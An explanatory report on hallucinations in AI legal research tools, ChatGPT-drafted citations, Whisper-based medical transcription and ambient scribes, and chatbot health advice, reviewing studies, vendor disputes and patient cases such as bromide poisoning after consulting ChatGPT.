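LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, dominate American legal research. Both began selling AI research tools in late 2023. The tools use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a legal database before answering. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and a Thomson Reuters executive said the design reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

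Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 questions. They registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick the ones that made the tools look bad. Eighty were general research questions, 70 concerned law that varies by place or had recently changed, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 had a false premise. One false-premise question asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on someone's solar panels.

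The researchers graded each answer as a whole. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. They counted it as incomplete if the tool refused, missed the question or gave no source for its main points. A separate grader regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original grade 85% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
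| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | just over 17% |

GPT-4, working without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the same questions, so searching a database helped. The low figure for Ask Practical Law AI is misleading because it failed to fully answer most questions. Among the answers it gave, its hallucination rate was close to GPT-4's.

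A legal AI tool can cite a real source and still give a false answer. Sometimes the search finds the wrong document. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine" in criminal law, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", which sounds similar but is unrelated. Sometimes the document is on the right subject but is no longer good law. Lexis+ AI described *Arturo D.*, a California ruling on car searches, as valid and cited the decision that overruled it as support.

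The model can also misread the right document. Westlaw's tool cited *Robers v. United States* for a rule about repaying fraudulent loans, although the Supreme Court had held the opposite. In another answer, it attributed a defendant company's announcement to a court. Judges usually describe the arguments they reject, so an opinion contains many sentences that do not state the law.

The tools hallucinated for different reasons. Poor searching contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% for Lexis+ AI and 61% for Westlaw. Westlaw's answers were also longer, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, which created more opportunities for false statements.

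False premises caused fewer problems than in the earlier study. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw's tool often corrected them. Ask Practical Law AI usually refused to answer, but in one case it accepted the premise that Justice Ginsburg had dissented from the Supreme Court's ruling on same-sex marriage, when she had in fact joined the majority. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' summary for general readers, the tool attributed her supposed dissent to her views on international copyright.

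### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's practice guides. A company spokesperson, quoted in Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*, said it was not meant for researching cases and statutes and that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was "the right tool for this work". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) agreed that the comparison with LexisNexis was unfair.

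The objection was fair, but Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers' several requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to LawSites' *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024). When the researchers ran their questions on it in late May, it hallucinated nearly twice as often as the product Thomson Reuters had said was the wrong one to test.

Thomson Reuters then said that its own testing showed accuracy of about 90%, "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Magesh and colleagues reply that they deliberately chose hard questions because lawyers most need to research those. They did not try to estimate the error rate in everyday use, and only the vendors know what customers ask. The 90% and 42% figures could therefore both be right. Even at 90% accuracy, one answer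 in ten would be wrong, although the tools had been advertised as almost free of hallucinations.

LexisNexis and Magesh and colleagues also disagreed about what counts as a hallucination. In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, LexisNexis said it had promised linked citations free of hallucinations, "not perfection". Magesh and colleagues object that a tool that linked every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* would meet that standard. When they asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it offered a real but obscure opinion by another judge.

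In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024), writing for Thomson Reuters as head of Westlaw product management, preferred the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean only fabrication. That word choice is reasonable, but it doesn't make the errors less serious, since a misstated holding is harder to detect than an invented case.

The results are also old. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution because the researchers appear to have tested earlier versions of the products, and Magesh and colleagues noticed answers changing during the study. But the problem has not disappeared. Demir's *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an October 2026 case in which a person who wrote several filings admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

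### Invented citations from eight generations of ChatGPT

Most of the invented cases that reach court come from using AI to draft documents, rather than from asking it about a named case. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) took court filings that contained AI hallucinations, worked out what prompts could have produced them, and gave the same 92 prompts to eight models. Each model had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025.

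The models produced more than 8,000 citations, which the researchers checked in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free database of court opinions. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case did not exist or if the name and the reference belonged to different cases. They did not count real cases that the models misdescribed, so the true error rate is higher.

The error rate fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a GPT-4o model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1. The rise is too large to be due to chance. Newer models also cite more cases per document, including less well-known ones. The median case cited by GPT-3.5 had more than 500 citations from other courts, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o model. Obscure cases are harder to get right, but they cannot fully explain the rise, because the GPT-4o models cited the widest range of cases and had the lowest error rates.

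Even a low rate matters in a document with many citations. If each citation has the same chance *p* of being invented, and one error does not make another more likely, the chance that a brief with 15 citations contains at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁵:

| Model | Invented, per citation | Average number in 15 | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 3.75 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, mid-2024 | 1.23% | 0.18 | 17% |
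| GPT-5.1 | 6.57% | 0.99 | 64% |

With 30 citations, the chance for the GPT-4o model rises from 17% to 31%.

Errors tend to cluster, so treating them as independent is a simplification. A model asked to support a hopeless argument may invent most of its cases, as probably happened in *Kruse v. Karlen*, where 22 of 24 were fictitious. A brief on a familiar point may contain no invented cases. Clustering leaves the average number of invented citations unchanged but concentrates them in fewer briefs. In the most extreme case, where every citation in a brief is invented or none is, only 6.57% of GPT-5.1's briefs would contain an invented case. The real figure is probably between that and the 64% estimated by assuming independence.

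### Five kinds of error, and how well software finds them

Liu and colleagues also tested whether AI can catch these errors. They identified five kinds of error in real filings and planted examples in excerpts from appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT. They added 300 model-written summaries of holdings from Dahl and colleagues' data. The models checking for errors could search CourtListener and the web. The table shows the share of each kind of error found by two of these models, GPT-5 in the researchers' own software and Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

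| Kind of error | What is wrong | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Non-existent citation | No such case | 100% | 94% |
| Case name mismatch | The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Incorrect pincite | Right case, but the wrong page for the point or quotation | 53% | 4% |
| Verbatim misquote | The quoted words are not in the case | 95% | 72% |
| Content misrepresentation | The case does not support the point | 83% | 66% |

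The best checkers find nearly all the invented cases. They do worse on misrepresented holdings, which are more likely to mislead a judge. Wrong page numbers were the hardest to catch, partly because free databases often lack the official ones.

False alarms are another problem. Only 41% of the passages that GPT-5 flagged contained a real error, compared with 76% for Claude Opus 4.8, which missed more errors. Some false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. Of 132 correct citations that the CourtListener lookup could not find, GPT-5 flagged 25% as hallucinated and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66%. A person without a Westlaw subscription would struggle to tell which warnings were right. The software also found more than ten mistakes by human lawyers, including "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*.

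Invented cases have also reached the commercial databases. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), when the judge in *Mata v. Avianca* attached the fake *Varghese* opinion to his order, Westlaw and Lexis both at first loaded the opinion's text with working links. Both now put a warning on decisions that discuss suspect citations. Lexis plans to label each one as a fictional citation, a false name on a real citation, a fictional quotation or a fictional holding. These labels cover every kind of error that Liu and colleagues list except wrong page numbers.

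### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

GPT-5.1's rate of 6.57% and the 33% for Westlaw's tool measure different things, so they don't show that GPT-5.1 is five times as reliable. Liu and colleagues counted citations, while Magesh and colleagues counted whole answers, any of which could fail because of one false sentence. If a memo cites five cases and each has a 6.57% chance of being invented, about 29% of such memos will contain at least one invented case, again assuming independence. That is close to Westlaw's figure, even though it excludes misstatements of real cases.

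Dahl and colleagues tested models on randomly chosen cases, including obscure ones, whereas a model drafting a brief can cite cases that appear often in its training data. GPT-4's hallucination rate was 58% in their study and 43% in Magesh and colleagues', but the two studies used different questions, grading and versions of the model.

The measured hallucination rate can depend on the database used to check citations. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, put 100 questions about Ukrainian law to four models and looked up every statute they cited in a database built from court decisions. Between 15% and 21% of the citations were missing from it and appeared to be hallucinated. Ten weeks later, checking the same answers against a much fuller version of the database gave rates of 0.1% to 1.1% and changed the models' ranking. All 54 citations missing from the smaller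 database were to real provisions.

### Models newer than GPT-5.1

Demir tested several models from 2026, including GPT-6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on multiple-choice questions rather than drafting. Each question gave a passage from a court opinion that cites a case, and asked which of several holdings the court had cited that case for. Demir removed the right holding from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, making "none of these" the correct answer.

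The six text-generating models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, and GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, did worst. Demir ran these inexpensive models with little or no intermediate reasoning, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026. Every option was a real holding, so the results also cannot show whether newer models invent fewer cases when drafting.

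Demir also tried "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev, chose a wrong holding in 30% of the questions where none of the listed holdings was right. Accepting Gemini's answer only when a decision model agreed with it halved the number of wrong citations. This caution also creates extra work for the lawyer, because Jev answered "none of these" to 26% of the questions where the right holding was on the list.

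## False text in medical transcripts and patient records

A line in a medical note is harder to check than a legal citation because its source is a conversation, often with no surviving recording, rather than a case that can be looked up. During 2023 and 2024, many hospitals and clinics began using ambient scribes, which record a visit, transcribe it and draft the note.

### From the consulting room to the signature

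An AI scribe records the visit on a phone or computer, and a speech model transcribes the recording. A language model then rewrites the transcript as a clinical note, usually with separate parts for the history, examination, diagnosis and plan. The clinician is supposed to correct the draft before signing it. Other doctors, pharmacists and insurers may later rely on the signed note.

False text can enter at any stage, even before the recording. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated visits in which interpreters made 20 mistakes. One scribe repeated 11 of them in its notes and another repeated 12. Such mistakes can appear even in a transcript that accurately records what the interpreter said.

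Transcription also introduces errors. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists working in Dutch report that their AI scribe transcribed pantoprazole, a stomach drug, as "plantenzorg" (plant care). Few doctors would miss that, but a wrong drug with a similar name would be much easier to overlook.

Even when the transcript is accurate, the language model must infer whom a remark concerned and whether a test has been done or is only planned. The cardiologists once read a draft and found the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a patient had described their history of cancer. The clinician reviewing a draft has to catch any errors from the earlier stages, usually from memory.

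### Why a speech model writes sentences over silence

OpenAI released Whisper, its speech model, in September 2022. Whisper converts audio into numbers and then writes the transcript piece by piece, much as a chatbot writes a reply, choosing each piece based on the audio and the text already written. Clear speech leaves few plausible choices, but silence, music or a humming fan rules out very little, so the choice then depends mainly on what tends to appear in transcripts.

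Whisper should leave silence blank, but if it writes a stray phrase, those words influence the next ones, and the phrase can grow into several sentences or repeat in a loop. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) attributes part of the problem to this feedback. Its proposed fix cut hallucinations on audio without speech by more than 80%, with no loss of accuracy on real speech.

Researchers can easily measure the fault with recordings that contain no speech, because any text produced is a hallucination. Barański and colleagues did this in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025). The large-v3 version of Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the recordings, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). The text was often a repeated acknowledgement, a phrase typical of subtitles or a marker for applause. Aparin, Popov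 and colleagues measured a rate of 86.88% for the same version on a different set of recordings, and cut it to 27.33% by adjusting the model's internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). These rates depend heavily on which sounds the researchers choose, and none of them is an estimate of how often Whisper invents text during a conversation.

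### The *Careless Whisper* experiment

In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested Whisper on nearly 40 hours of speech from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The interviewees talked about their lives, described pictures and retold fairy tales. The researchers cut the speech into 13,140 clips averaging 10 seconds and ran them through Whisper twice in April and May 2023.

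Whisper's hallucinations tended to change from one run to the next, so the researchers looked for clips whose two Whisper transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, then checked those by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any hallucination that was the same in both transcripts.

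Apart from the invented text, Whisper's transcripts were often highly accurate. When one speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper transcribed this correctly, then added several invented sentences, including a claim that he "killed a number of people". It followed a remark about a rescuer being on the way with an invented mention of a worker "who sustained critical shock". It also added "Thank you for watching!" to the end of a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince.

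Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the hallucinated transcripts harmful, in three overlapping groups:

- 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes.
- 13% contained invented names, relationships or states of health.
- 8% imitated a broadcaster, thanked an audience or gave a web address.

The invented details about people's health are the most worrying for a medical record. But none of the clips came from a medical visit, and the researchers judged text "harmful" by what it could do if somebody relied on it.

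Whisper hallucinated on 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of clips from other speakers. The researchers suspected that pauses contributed to the difference, because 41% of the average clip from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15% for other speakers. Within each group, though, clips with hallucinations contained only slightly more silence than clips without them (42.4% against 40.6% for speakers with aphasia). A statistical model that accounted for other traits did link hallucination to both silence and the number of words spoken. The recordings without speech are stronger evidence that silence contributes to hallucination.

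The phrases about watching and subscribing suggest that Whisper was trained on captioned online video. Koenecke and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI used Whisper to transcribe more than a million hours of YouTube videos. Those transcripts were used to train GPT-4, so the reports provide little evidence about Whisper's own training data.

OpenAI updated Whisper in late 2023. When the researchers reran the 187 clips that December, only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of them from speakers with aphasia. In the spring, the same clips had produced hallucinations in 83% of runs, so the improvement is too large to be due to chance.

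Speech services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and RevAI produced no comparable hallucinations on the 187 clips, and the researchers concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison favours these services because it used only clips on which Whisper had failed. Newer speech models from other developers have since shown the same fault, and in *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) several of them wrote text for more than a quarter of the files that contained only noise.

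### Nabla and seven million visits

In October 2024 the Associated Press reported that hospitals were relying on Whisper. For the article, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*, Burke and Schellmann (2024) interviewed more than a dozen engineers and researchers. Schellmann also co-wrote *Careless Whisper*. A University of Michigan researcher who studied public meetings had found hallucinations in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected, and a developer had found them in nearly all of 26,000 transcripts. These rates are far above the 1.4% found in 10-second clips, perhaps partly because a full recording gives Whisper many more chances to err.

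OpenAI had warned against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but Nabla built a medical scribe on it. Burke and Schellmann reported that more than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using the tool, and that it had transcribed an estimated 7 million visits. Nabla deleted the original audio for what its chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected that errors can't be caught without the recordings.

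Burke and Schellmann identified no injured patient and no specific false statement in a Nabla note. One of their most quoted examples, an invented drug called "hyperactivated antibiotics", came from a Whisper transcript, not a patient's record. They acknowledged that the effect on patients is hard to know because medical visits are confidential.

Nabla (2024) replied two days later in *How Nabla uses Whisper*. It had trained its own version of the model on 7,000 hours of medical conversations, and it did not put the transcript directly into the record. A language model split each draft note into separate facts and checked them against the transcript and other information about the patient. Clinicians could keep the audio of a visit if their employer allowed it and the patient agreed. Nabla argued that storing recordings by default would create more privacy and ethical problems than it solved.

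Nabla followed this with *Assessing the reliability of Nabla's speech-to-text engine* (2024), which reported that its model produced no hallucinations on the 187 clips from *Careless Whisper*. Human reviewers compared the results with the correct transcripts. This is good evidence that retraining removed those particular failures. It is weaker evidence about Nabla's own failures because, as with the rival services, the clips were chosen because Whisper had made mistakes on them.

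The fact check can remove a claim that the language model added while drafting, but it may miss a sentence that the speech model invented, because that sentence is already in the transcript used to check the note. Nabla said that across 9 million visits users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue. That is some reassurance, though clinicians can report only the errors they notice.

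The 1.4% hallucination rate is per 10-second clip, so multiplying it by 7 million visits, which gives about 98,000 false transcripts, ignores the length of each visit. A 15-minute visit contains 90 such clips. If each had an independent 1.4% chance of a hallucination, 72% of visits, or about 5 million, would contain at least one. Neither total is a sound estimate, because Nabla had retrained the model, Whisper had improved since spring 2023, and a false line in a transcript does not necessarily reach the signed note. Health-ISAC's *Hacking Healthcare* (2024), a health-sector security bulletin, also cautioned against assuming that Nabla's product shared all of Whisper's faults.

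### Summaries and replies to patients

Medical software also uses language models to summarise consultations and hospital stays. In 2024, Texas's attorney general reached a settlement with one vendor, Pieces Technologies, over its accuracy claims. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, examined notes that models wrote from consultations. Clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them, while the notes omitted 3.45% of the content they were checked for. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the clinicians considered 44% of the hallucinations serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

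At a rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence note would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination if errors were independent. The 1.47% figure covers 18 experimental set-ups rather than a single product. Asgari and several co-authors worked at Tortus AI, which has a commercial interest in this kind of software.

Language models also draft replies to the messages that patients send through hospital websites. *The impact of responding to patient messages with large language model assistance* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2023; final version in *The Lancet Digital Health*, 2024) tested this with GPT-4, using 100 invented scenarios about cancer patients, each with a question. Six oncologists first answered questions by hand, then reviewed and edited GPT-4's drafts without being told whether a person or a model had written them.

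The oncologists considered 58.3% of the drafts fit to send unedited and 82.1% safe, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the lead researchers worked. They judged that 7.1% could put the patient at risk if left uncorrected, and that 0.6% could lead to death. The 2023 preprint gives 7.7% for severe harm. With only 100 scenarios, 0.6% can represent only a few judgements, perhaps one.

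Most of the dangerous draft replies failed to tell a patient to seek care urgently, which is a misleading omission or a wrong clinical judgement rather than a hallucination. Harvard Medical School's *Responding to patient messages using LLMs* notes that the errors tended not to come from false medical facts.

When oncologists edited GPT-4's drafts, the resulting replies were closer in length and content to the drafts than to the replies the same doctors had written by hand. The doctors may have kept the drafts' extra material because it was useful, as Mass General Brigham suggests. But the drafts also gave fewer direct instructions than the doctors did, and a doctor editing a draft may not notice that an instruction is missing.

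Clinicians discarded most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health workers in New York from October 2023 to August 2024 and found that they used 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports low use in hospital trials and notes that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. Discarding and editing drafts limits the danger but takes up much of the time the tool was supposed to save.

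### Error rates in everyday use

The most useful evidence from real visits comes from the University of California, Davis. In July and August 2024, 31 physicians there used an ambient scribe for 7,545 notes. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked them to assess some of their own drafts, usually within hours of the visit. The physicians rated 356 notes for four kinds of error, and scored how badly each error could hurt the patient if it stayed in the note:

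| Kind of error | Share of notes | Share with a serious error of this kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental omission | 18% | 2% |
| Hallucination | 11.5% | 2.5% |
| Real information included or attributed wrongly | 9.3% | 1.4% |
| Bias | 1.1% | 0.6% |

The physician considered 5.3% of the drafts to contain an error that posed a serious risk if uncorrected. One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, though the doctor had not proposed it. Another recorded diabetes in a patient who did not have it. About two-thirds of the drafts had no faults.

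These physicians had volunteered for the trial, and they assessed fewer than 5% of the notes. They graded notes from their own visits with no recording to compare against, so if a physician had forgotten what was said or overlooked an error, the results would not show it.

*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations and obtained 565 notes. The researchers had transcripts of the consultations, but none involved real patients, and many were role-played. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each suspected error. After this review, 31.3% of the notes still had at least one error. Two clinicians checked separate samples of the findings. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12.

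Some of the errors could have affected treatment if the patients had been real. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin, which could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Two of the scribes produced physical examination findings for telephone consultations. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note gave it as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

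A scribe in a hospital can usually access the patient's name and the visit date, which these products lacked. Excluding invented identities and dates, the rate falls to 24.8%. The standard for counting errors has a much larger effect. Fox and colleagues found that between 28% and 97% of a sample of notes contained an error, depending on how strictly reviewers had to confirm each error. It is therefore partly a coincidence that they found faults in about a third of their notes, as Taylor and colleagues did.

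Notes written by people contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a comparison in which an AI scribe vendor found hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes and 20% of physicians' own notes for the same visits. The vendor had an interest in the result, and a standard that flags a fifth of physicians' notes may be too strict. The extra risk from an AI scribe is the difference between the two rates, which few researchers have measured.

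### Whether clinicians catch the errors

None of this work directly measures how many false statements clinicians remove before signing, which would require comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note. Fox and colleagues state that their results do not show what a signing clinician catches.

Taylor and colleagues' data on editing is hard to interpret. In 960 notes with a record of edits, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes untouched. Some made almost no changes and others rewrote most of the text. An untouched note may have been correct, since most of the assessed drafts had no faults, and a heavily edited note may still contain a serious false statement.

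Errors that patients find are clearer cases, because the clinician's review has already missed them. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes several collected by Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog. One scribe dropped "null" from the test result "null demyelination", which meant no damage to the covering of the nerves, and the patient learned of a condition that the test had not found. Another scribe recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, although the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Healthwatch warned that such errors may stay in the record if the patient does not notice them.

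After kidney stone surgery in Australia, Rebecca Green read the letter her urologist had sent to her family doctor. Gefen (2026) reports in *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* that the letter described her as taking small doses of psychedelic mushrooms and suggested that this might explain earlier bleeding around her kidney. She had never taken them. Green was receiving compensation for a workplace injury and feared that a record of illegal drug use would damage her claim. The urologist apologised and corrected the letter. She thought the error had come from dictation or transcription, but could not determine exactly how it had happened.

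## Wrong health advice given directly to patients

When a patient asks a chatbot for advice, no clinician reads the answer before the patient acts on it. Doctors have described two people who came to hospital after relying on ChatGPT. In a third incident, an American non-profit withdrew its chatbot because the chatbot had given weight-loss advice on a site for people with eating disorders.

### Double vision after a heart procedure

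A 63-year-old man in Switzerland had a catheter procedure to treat atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause blood clots. Over the next four days he had several spells of double vision that passed without treatment. According to *Delayed diagnosis of a transient ischemic attack caused by ChatGPT* (Saenger, Hunger and colleagues, 2024), he first contacted his heart specialist, who considered the symptoms harmless after-effects and told him to see a general practitioner or go to an emergency department if they returned.

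When the symptoms returned, the man asked ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) about them. He suspected a stroke but hoped for a milder explanation that would let him avoid going to hospital. ChatGPT replied that visual disturbances were possible after the procedure, and he stayed at home, relieved. About 24 hours later he had a third episode and called an ambulance.

A neurologist found tingling, reduced feeling and clumsiness in the patient's left hand. Scans showed no stroke, and the symptoms disappeared within an hour in the stroke unit. The doctors diagnosed a transient ischaemic attack, a brief loss of blood supply to part of the brain that can precede a full stroke. He had been taking a drug to prevent clots, so they switched him to a different one and added others. He went home after two days with no lasting deficits.

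Saenger and colleagues obtained the chat log, which is rare in reports of this kind. They compared the answer he got with the answer to a question they had reworded, and put both questions to Google Bard as well:

| | The patient's question | The doctors' version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording | "Is it possible to have visual disturbance after catheter ablation?" | "I have visual disturbances after catheter ablation. Could this be a stroke?" |
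| ChatGPT | Yes. Possible causes are medication, blood pressure and nerve stimulation. Tell your doctor, but most cases soon pass | This is not an expected side effect and could be a stroke. Do not delay seeking care |
| Google Bard | Yes. Possible causes include tiny blood clots travelling to the brain. See a doctor right away | Yes, it could be a sign of stroke. See a doctor right away |

The doctors' version of the question makes clear that the symptoms are happening now and includes the diagnosis, so a patient who had never thought of a stroke could not have asked it. Bard's answer to the original question is a fairer comparison, because it mentioned clots and urged a prompt visit without any hint from the user.

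The most dangerous fault in ChatGPT's answer was that it left out the one explanation that required an ambulance. The answer also claimed that doctors may perform the procedure near nerves and tissues associated with the eyes, which is not true of a heart procedure and made the harmless explanation sound more plausible.

The case report's title names ChatGPT as the cause of the delay, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. ChatGPT had told the man to inform his doctor, and his specialist had told him to get help if the symptoms came back, but he did neither. He later called the chatbot's answer a "valuable, precise and understandable risk assessment" and the doctors' explanations "partly incomprehensible", so the answer probably influenced him. The harm is documented but mild, because the day's delay caused no known injury.

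Doctors Lucijanic, Likic and Krecak disputed the seriousness of the delay in a letter to the journal titled "Delayed diagnosis of nonspecific symptoms requiring overdiagnosis and overtreatment?" If the symptoms were too vague to justify an emergency visit, the reassurance from ChatGPT and the specialist was less of a mistake. The lead author, under the spelling Sänger, replied in March 2024 with *Nonspecific symptoms post-pulmonary vein isolation*, which cited a case of stroke after the same procedure in a patient taking anticoagulants, and an article on preventing strokes after transient attacks. A third letter, *The double-edged nature of ChatGPT in self-diagnosis* (Koga, 2024), cited several studies of how well ChatGPT suggests possible diagnoses.

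### Three months of sodium bromide

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department in Seattle because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. He had no psychiatric history and at first said he took no medicines or supplements. During his first day in hospital he grew more paranoid, saw and heard things that were not there, and tried to escape. The doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic.

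His blood tests pointed to the cause. Sodium carries most of the positive charge in blood, while chloride and bicarbonate carry most of the negative charge. Subtracting those two from sodium normally leaves a small positive number, called the anion gap. The man's result was strongly negative (in milliequivalents per litre):

141 (sodium) − 126 (chloride) − 36 (bicarbonate) = −21

A result that low suggests the chloride reading is wrong. The hospital's chloride test also reacts to bromide, a chemically similar substance, and a separate test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre of blood. That is about 230 times the normal maximum of 7.3, as Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* notes.

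Bromide was once a common ingredient in sedatives, and doctors in the early 20th century linked it to as many as 8% of psychiatric admissions. American regulators removed it from medicines between 1975 and 1989. Bromide poisoning, called bromism, is usually reversible. The man received intravenous fluids and spent three weeks in hospital. Two weeks after going home, he was still well without medication.

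As he recovered, he said he had read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride) and was surprised to find advice only on cutting sodium. He had studied nutrition at college, so he decided to experiment on himself by removing chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

Eichenberger and colleagues never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. They inferred from the timing that he had used ChatGPT 3.5 or 4.0. They wrote that he had read that bromide could replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what chloride can be replaced with, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

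Press accounts made the evidence sound firmer than it is. *Diagnostic dilemma* states as fact that ChatGPT suggested swapping the two salts, and that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The case report gives the doctors' question, which doesn't mention food. Bromide is a reasonable answer to a general chemistry question. If the man received a similar reply, nobody can tell without the log whether it was a misleading omission or, because he had said he wanted something to eat, a dangerous falsehood.

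The man's own habits may have contributed. He distilled his own water and ate an extremely restrictive vegetarian diet that had left him deficient in several vitamins. The psychiatrist Dr Packer wrote in *Bromine and Bromism* (Psychiatric Times, 2025) that the distilled water would make any psychiatrist ask about earlier paranoid tendencies or an unhealthy fixation on pure food, but that people can develop bromism without that history. The bromide measurement leaves little doubt that bromide poisoned him.

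The case report gives no date for the poisoning. The man used bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT, which became public at the end of November 2022, so he cannot have reached hospital before the end of February 2023. The report appeared on 5 August 2025, but its reference number, as printed in mivision's *ChatGPT query leads to hospitalisation* (2025), contains the year 2024. The journal therefore probably received the manuscript in 2024, which would place the poisoning in 2023 or 2024.

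This harm is also documented and is much more serious than the Swiss case, although the evidence about ChatGPT's answer is weaker. OpenAI did not dispute the account when a reporter asked about it. According to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT*, a spokesperson pointed to terms of use that tell people not to rely on the output as a substitute for professional advice.

### Tessa, the eating disorders chatbot

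Tessa was a chatbot on the website of the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit. University researchers wrote its conversations, and X2AI (later renamed Cass) ran the software. Tessa used prewritten replies to lead users through eight sessions on topics such as body image and exercise.

Before NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022, Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had found that the chatbot's scripted replies did not always suit what users wrote. In *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (2022), they reviewed conversations with 2,409 users. One user, asked to list some good qualities, answered with self-hatred, and Tessa replied "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" Another recalled feeling best about their body when they were underweight and could see their bones, and Tessa praised the answer. The researchers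 replaced most of the stock praise with neutral wording and used software that classed comments as positive, negative or unsure, so that Tessa could choose a more fitting reply.

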